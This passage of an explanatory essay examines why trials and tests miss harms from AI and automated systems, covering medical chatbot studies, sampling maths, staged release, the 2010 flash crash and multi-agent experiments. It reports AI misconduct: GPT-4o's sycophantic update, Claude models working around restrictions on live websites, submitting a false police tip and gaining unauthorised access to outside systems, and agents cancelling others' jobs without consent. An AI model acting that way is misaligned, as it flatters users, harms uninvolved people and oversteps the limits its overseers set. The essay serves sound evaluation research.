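In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent when they had the whole scenario. Often they had too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out necessary details in 16. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can help identify gallstones.

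An even larger loss came afterwards, when users had to decide what to believe. The models had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 percent of the final answers included one. On average, a conversation contained 2.2 possible conditions, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39 percent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

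The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue. But the same symptoms without a sudden onset can mean meningitis, so telling the second person to lie down was still dangerous.

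In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated twelve of the longest conversations using an instrument designed for medical school admissions. The models were generally polite but rarely asked targeted questions. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, for example, but users of the models had to work out for themselves which facts mattered. One user who had been vomiting and in pain for months asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the model replied that it could not find the information.

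### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on a topic while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

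*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation, which it calls the "preformulation gap". The writer of an exam question chooses which facts to include, but patients have to choose for themselves what to report, and doctors help them by taking a history. Taking a history is a large part of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Exams leave this stage out, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can manage it.

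Bean and colleagues tested a potentially cheaper substitute for human participants by having a second language model, GPT-4o, play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time and chose the right action 57 percent of the time, both well above the human results. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

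The simulation was too optimistic, but it could still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios would give people trouble. It only weakly predicted which action people would choose, and it did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition. The simulated patients probably read and described the scenario much as the assisting model would. Some human participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back symptoms to test the chatbot.

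### Whether newer models do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. The researchers expected newer models to do better in exams but were unsure whether users would benefit.

Some later tests have again left out the users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the service advised waiting 24 to 48 hours for an evaluation in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, if friends or family had played down the symptoms. Such results can depend on the format of the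 test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models on medical cases presented both as exam questions and in a patient's words. Changing the format altered the scores, but in different directions in the paper's two studies.

A trial in China comes closer to repeating the original design. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* compares people using DeepSeek models with people using an ordinary web search, 6,360 in all, and also tests the models alone. The trial is complete, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

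In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 American adults, some people got an ordinary chatbot and others got an agent that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and the agents' users were more likely to feel prepared. This suggests that better design can recover some of the information that users leave out. But people can feel prepared without making better decisions. In the British trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

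Trained users seem to get more out of the models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 percent with a model's help. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent, but doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials with clinicians and found that a person with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

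So the gap has probably not closed, but its size for the models people now use is unknown. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss depends on how people judge advice, which a more knowledgeable model does not necessarily improve.

### An update that users liked

A trial with real users can still miss a harm if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

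For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the model's training. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's standard tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as conversation and personality. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version in a comparison test and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the update's behaviour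 felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The comparison test was a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' immediate approval, then took that same approval as evidence that the model was good. The boiler whose two safeguards were set with the same faulty gauge had a similar weakness.

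By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The update did not meet OpenAI's published specification, which discourages sycophancy, so the episode was not strictly an interaction failure. Still, the fault was in how the model treated people, and the company found it only after releasing the model to all its users.

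OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. That promise will be hardest to keep in the situation that led to it, when users in a trial like the update and only a few testers are uneasy.

### How many users a trial needs

Rare harms are difficult to find even with the right measure. Suppose a product seriously harms a fraction p of its users, each independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a trial of n users comes to harm is:

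(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a technology harms a fraction p of its users, the chance that a trial of n users finds no harm falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If a trial finds no harm, the researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

| Users in a trial that finds no harm | Upper limit on the rate | People harmed among a billion users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
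| 1,298 | 1 in 433 | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

A trial as large as the British one could find no harm from a product that would later injure two million people. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 100,000 takes about 300,000 users, even if the researchers notice every case. If they notice only one case in ten, they need about three million.

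Trials must be much larger when the harm also happens to people who never use the product. If a mental health crisis affects 10 people in 100,000 each year and a chatbot raises this to 11, researchers would need to follow about 16 million people with the chatbot and another 16 million without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers can run far smaller trials if they know who is most at risk. Suppose a harm affects 1 percent of a vulnerable group that makes up one in 1,000 users, and nobody else. The rate across all users is one in 100,000, but a trial within the group would need only about 300 people to rule the harm out. Such a trial is ethically difficult because it exposes the people most likely to be harmed, and researchers would have to supervise them closely. They would also have to identify the group in advance. If the group is people with a history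 of mental illness, a trial that excludes them as a precaution would miss the harm altogether.

### Releasing in stages

Companies can test a product on millions of people by treating its release as a trial. In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The stages can also be increasingly capable versions of the product. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse.

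The main benefit of gradual release is that fewer people are exposed to a mistake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the flattering update, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An update that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people if it reached all of them, but 50 if OpenAI stopped the release at 1 percent of users.

Gradual release works only if the company can recognise the harm during the early stage. A company that watched only its approval ratings would have extended the flattering update to everyone sooner. Fifty serious cases among five million people are also easy to overlook, especially if the victims blame themselves or stop using the product.

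The company must also be able to withdraw the product. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls, but Meta cannot recall Llama 3, which people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Some effects on users also remain after a product is gone. When free formula ran out, some mothers no longer produced enough milk to breastfeed.

### Tests on live websites

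Making a trial more realistic can make it more informative, but also more dangerous. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On one of these pages, the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and submitted a false tip.

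Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached any detectives. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) noted that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

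The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic described that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July the company had already disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

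The Philadelphia test shows how a harmless-looking task can do harm because of where it is done. A model that performs tasks on enough random pages will eventually submit a form that has consequences. NORAD had the opposite problem in 1979, when test data got into its live warning display.

The detectives in Philadelphia had not agreed to take part either, and would have had no reason to think that a tip came from a test. Participants in the medical trial, by contrast, consented and knew that the illness was imaginary.

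Cutting off internet access protects outsiders but makes tests less realistic. A copy of a website contains only the traps its builders thought of, and a model may behave differently if it can tell the site is fake. Researchers could keep some realism by letting models read live pages while blocking anything they try to send. They would learn what a model attempts to do, but not how people would react to its messages.

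### Harms that develop after the trial

Some harms appear only after months or years of use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes one of the longer experiments with chatbots, which lasted 28 days. Its 981 participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

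Researchers from MIT and OpenAI published the trial's first results in 2025. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Those who spoke to it did better at first than those who typed, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so these results do not show that chatbots make people lonely. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between voice and text, for example, but the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare with the users.

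Four weeks is also too short to detect some of the effects people worry about. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that workers who rely on automation for a long time can lose the skills they would need if it failed. An AI assistant might improve a doctor's accuracy on the first day, but over five years the doctor might become less accurate when the assistant is unavailable. A study that gave doctors a few dozen questions would record only the improvement. Researchers who follow separate individuals, for however long, will also miss effects that appear only when many people use a technology at once.

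A practical problem with longer trials is that the product changes while they run. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. A year-long trial would have tested several versions and produced results after OpenAI had replaced most of them.

People also find new uses for a product. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A trial designed around the earlier uses would not have covered this, so companies need to keep monitoring how people use their products after release.

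Usage records help, but they usually end when the conversation does. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, over 28 weeks of 2025. The records include people's symptoms, the advice they got and what they said they would do next. Checking whether the advice was right would require linking these anonymous sessions to medical records to find out what illness each person turned out to have.

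Complaints and lawsuits start with people who say they were harmed. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

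If true, the allegations would show that such harm happens, but not how often. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have a crisis in any given week even without the chatbot, and a few of them will have been talking to it shortly before. Estimating the chatbot's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version. OpenAI has records of who used which version and when, but outsiders would need its cooperation or a court order to study them.

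## Failures that appear only when many use a technology at once

A tool can serve each of its users well and still leave them worse off as a group. This can happen because the tool makes the same mistake for everyone, because users' automated systems react to one another, or because each user's gain comes at other people's expense. Researchers find such failures by reconstructing past disasters, testing AI agents in groups, and simulating whole populations.

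### Employers who share a screening tool

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use one screening tool with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

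In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a more accurate tool can give the employers that share it worse staff, even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates by its own evaluation or by a common algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

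Suppose that one of many applicants is outstanding and worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, while the others are worth nothing extra. A firm's own evaluation ranks her first 50 percent of the time. The tool ranks her first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent of the time.

If both firms rely on their own evaluations, the firm that chooses first hires her half the time. When it misses her, the other firm also has a 50 percent chance of hiring her, so one of them gets her 75 percent of the time. If both use the tool, they hire the top two names on a single list, and she is one of them only 72 percent of the time. Although the tool is better than either firm's own evaluation, she is less likely to be hired when both use it because it replaces two opinions with one.

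Each firm still gains by adopting it. Averaged over choosing first and choosing second, one firm's results are:

| | Rival uses its own evaluation | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluation | 37.5 | 35 |
| Firm uses the tool | 45 | 36 |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 36 each instead of the 37.5 they would get if neither used it. Their combined total would be highest, at 80, if only one used the tool. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver finds it worth taking.

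The general proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second name on the same list. A firm that chooses second must also do better, on average, when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the firms' own evaluations are, there is a more accurate tool that both firms would adopt even though it would make their combined results worse. Many tools would not cause this loss. In the example, sharing the tool becomes better for both firms once it ranks the outstanding applicant in the top two more than 75 percent of the time.

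The loss in the example is also small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. This is reassuring about the quality of the people hired, but every employer could still reject the same applicant for the same mistaken reason.

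AI agents that run on the same model can also crowd into the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.0 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent's prompt also contained a different number, but only 5.1 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Different numbers raised Gemini groups from 5.0 to 7.25. Agents sent about the same overall share of requests to the most popular option whether their numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from spreading requests better within each group. Different numbers did not help a third model, Haiku, which chose the most popular option every time.

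### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had previously spent more than five hours selling that many contracts,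 partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, rarely hold on to what they buy, so their heavy trading didn't mean that many investors wanted to buy. The rule would have been reasonable if it had. The traders first bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold, then began to unload them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and the selling program sold faster in response to the extra volume. Under the rule, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to keep any.

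The E-mini fell by about 3 percent in those four minutes. In one 14-second span after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about the same time, too fast for anyone to step in. Meanwhile, other traders were buying the cheap E-mini and selling the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

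At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers appeared, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

The trouble in individual shares then got worse because many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused automatically after a large price move, so that staff could check the data. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent that firms post because a rule requires them to always offer a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back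 at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those before the crash.

By the regulators' account, this was an interaction failure. The selling program followed its rule, and the firms' safety pauses worked as intended. Testing the program alone would have shown that it sold 9 percent of the trading volume, but not that its sales would help raise that volume.

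### What researchers dispute about the crash

The cause of the crash is less clear than the sequence of trades. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way while prices fell as they had before. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. Regulators reached broadly the same conclusion, but their account was based partly on the same researchers' preliminary analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

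Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across exchanges. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices drifted apart before the crash and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. The mutual fund company sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, at an estimated loss of $99 million to $230 million, which would make it as much a victim as a cause. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale*, and Yueshen says the true cause is still not understood.

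US authorities also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, for "spoofing", or placing large orders he meant to cancel. Sarao admitted to the CFTC in 2016 that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. A court found that his actions had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. If spoofing was essential to the crash, misuse played a larger part than regulators first implied.

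In *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper with the same title as Kirilenko's, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Imbalances among orders that far from the market price had little or no effect on later prices. They think the large sale and the unsettled market are enough to explain the crash, but they are less sure that the five-second halt ended it. Reports of trades in a major fund had been arriving later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started to label these reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though the paper calls this idea preliminary.

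### Costs that fall on other people

Some group failures can occur without a shared error or a chain reaction. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and each sends ten applications. Employers choose at random, so each person has about a 10 percent chance of a job. One of them then gets an AI tool that writes 100 applications as easily as ten. She applies for every job, and her chance rises to about 63 percent. Once everyone uses the tool this way, each person's chance is back to about 10 percent, and employers have ten times as many applications to read.

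A trial that gave the tool to a few job seekers would show a large benefit, but that benefit is an advantage over people without the tool, and it disappears when they get it too. Employers might then adopt a common screening tool to handle the extra applications, and so cause the problem that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

Economists call such side effects externalities. The usual remedies are to charge users for the harm they cause, limit how much each may use, or put one person in charge of the shared resource. All of these require somebody with authority over the whole group.

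### Teams of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ, and in collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that shared a goal and ran on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both,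 because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching the required 27 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 and 1 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

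Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also handle it. Some agents noticed harm but left it alone because it was outside their assigned part. Teams were also less likely to test the finished software on patient data, notice that it missed cases, or try to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The adjustment explained much less of the gap on the news task. The researchers also relied on a language model to identify the behaviours in the agents' records.

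Group chats and reviews by fellow agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A similar combination worked best when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients.

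The single agent is a convenient standard for judging the teams, but not necessarily the right one. Software that caught fewer cases also cost less, so the teams were partly striking a different balance between two stated goals. The result is worrying because often no agent seems to have considered that balance for the system as a whole.

### One agent for each person

People with different aims will often send their own agents to compete for the same resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups of such agents with a single coordinator that acts for everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models.

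In the budget setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent submit jobs overnight, and the budget could not cover every job. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. As the group grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually produced more value overall, so a score for the whole group would have hidden the harm to the people who lost their jobs' results.

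Being able to send messages helped agents with the budget but not always at the clinic, where they could also leave information in shared patient notes. Opus 5 agents both booked urgent patients and rebooked the people they displaced 70 percent of the time when they could send messages, and 81 percent of the time when they could not.

No remedy worked everywhere. Adding an agent to lead the team improved results in the budget setting, but giving one agent sole control of the checkout hardly helped with group orders. The agent placing the group order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46 percent when those runs were repeated without the block. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's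 results above the coordinator's.

In Hammond's terms, the agents that ignored a message were miscoordinating, while those that cancelled other people's jobs were in conflict. A coordinator avoids much of this because it receives everyone's requests. Strangers who share a website may have no coordinator and no reason to accept one, so the website's owner may be the only party able to add a safeguard.

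*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores collusion, which neither experiment tested, through a hypothetical scenario in which agents trading electricity collude without any explicit agreement. It also considers trading agents that follow one another and make the market unstable. Such scenarios can identify a danger, but they do not measure how likely it is.

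### Simulating a population

Researchers cannot rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with a different selling rule, but they can use agent-based simulation as a substitute. They give each simulated person, firm or machine a rule for how to behave, specify who can influence whom, and have a computer apply the rules step by step. Chance usually plays a part, so they repeat the run many times. They then change one setting at a time and look for a tipping point, where a small change in the setting greatly changes the outcome.

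Suppose a very large number of AI agents exchange information. An agent that believes a false report sends it to four others at random, and each recipient has probability q of accepting it without checking. On average, each misled agent misleads up to 4q more. The tipping point is q = 25 percent, where 4q reaches one.

| Chance of accepting without checking, q | New agents misled by each, on average | Chance that the report spreads widely | Share of all agents misled if it does |
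|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | about 0 | – |
| 30% | 1.2 | 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 2 | 91% | 80% |

At 20 percent, the report misleads only about five agents on average before it dies out. At 30 percent, it still dies out in six runs out of ten, so someone who ran the simulation once could easily miss the danger. This example is simple enough to solve with equations, but simulation becomes useful when the agents differ, learn from experience or mostly talk to their neighbours.

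The researcher can also test remedies, such as letting each agent send the report to only three others. This limit keeps the report from spreading widely if recipients accept it 30 percent of the time. But if they accept it 50 percent of the time, each misled agent still misleads 1.5 others on average, and the limit fails. The result therefore depends on the acceptance rate, which the researcher may have guessed.

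### Language models as simulated people

In traditional simulations, the simulated people follow very simple rules. Some researchers now use language models to play the people, since a model can respond to news, hold a conversation and give reasons. It is hard to show that a model responds as people would.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them. The simulated people reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This result concerns individuals answering questions separately, so it provides little evidence of what they would do once they began to react to one another.

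Less detailed simulations can be badly wrong even about individuals. In the British trial of medical chatbots, the language model that played patients did much better than real people, and its choices varied far too little.

A lack of variety matters even more in a group. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, a hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the second person instead needs two others, the riot stops at one person, although the average threshold has barely changed. If everyone had the average threshold, no riot would start. A language model could therefore imitate the average person very well and still predict the wrong outcome for the crowd.

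The experiments on AI teams avoid part of this problem because their language models represent AI agents rather than people. The results apply most directly to the models and tasks the researchers tested, and a new model may behave differently.

### When the rules are guesses

A simulation can show that a failure is possible even if its rules are guesses. If sensible individual behaviour produces a crash in the simulation, then sensible behaviour does not always prevent one. The simulation cannot show how likely the failure is in the real world, and more runs would only give a more precise estimate of its likelihood under the guessed rules.

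A simulation can reproduce a past event without explaining it correctly, because different rules can lead to the same result. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which a large sale causes a flash crash. In it, the probability of another crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up the available orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. The simulation fits the data, but they say other explanations are possible, and they had no access to the programs that firms were running on the day of the real crash.

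A researcher who does not know the right rule can try many plausible ones. A remedy that works under nearly all of them deserves more confidence than one that works only under the researcher's favourite. If a remedy works under some rules but not others, as with the limit on sending false reports, the researcher at least learns what to measure. For false reports, the owners of the AI agents could plant harmless ones and count how many their agents accept.

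## Scenarios, games and forecasts

A simulation needs rules for how people and machines behave. For an international crisis, or a technology that nobody has built yet, researchers may have no rules they trust. They can instead ask people to write stories about possible futures, act them out or estimate how likely they are.

To prevent a failure, somebody has to imagine it, somebody has to judge how likely it is, and somebody with enough authority has to act. Scenarios and games mainly help people imagine failures, and forecasts help them judge how likely those failures are.

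### Scenario planning

A scenario is an account of how the future might unfold. Planners begin with a decision and list the forces that could affect it. They often pick the two forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, and combine two possible outcomes of each to get four futures. They write a short history of each future, check how the proposed decision would turn out in all four, and choose early signs that would show which one is approaching.

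Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to expand its telephone advice line. It doesn't know whether most people will ask a chatbot about their symptoms first, or whether chatbots will become good at asking questions. If nearly everyone uses chatbots that ask poor questions, emergency wards may fill with people who waited too long to seek care. The ministry could prepare by having hospitals record which patients had consulted a chatbot.

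The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In 1972 Pierre Wack's planning team showed managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Producers did cut supply in late 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that the exercise had prepared Shell's managers to recognise the crisis and respond. This is his account of his own team's work, and nobody can tell how Shell would have done without the exercise. Wack also admitted that an earlier set of scenarios had failed because it combined obvious uncertainties without helping managers decide anything.

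AI developers and regulators have been slow to take up such methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists scenario planning among techniques that are common in other fields but not yet widely used to assess AI risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, recommends scenario mapping and simulation for structural risks. Some published scenarios state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to check later. In one scenario from *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, AI fails to deliver the quick economic gains investors expected, and private investors stop funding huge new training facilities.

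Scenarios normally come without probabilities, and vivid detail can mislead people who try to estimate them. Every added detail makes a story less likely, since one more thing has to come true, but often makes it more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion was only one of the events that could lead to a break. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found that experts who worked through several scenarios could end up with probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

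People can also mistake a scenario for something that happened. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI drone attacked its operator for interfering with its mission. Kilian recounts that the story spread around the world before the Air Force explained, a day later, that the simulation had been a thought experiment.

### The premortem

A premortem is a quick way to find weaknesses in a plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been read, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

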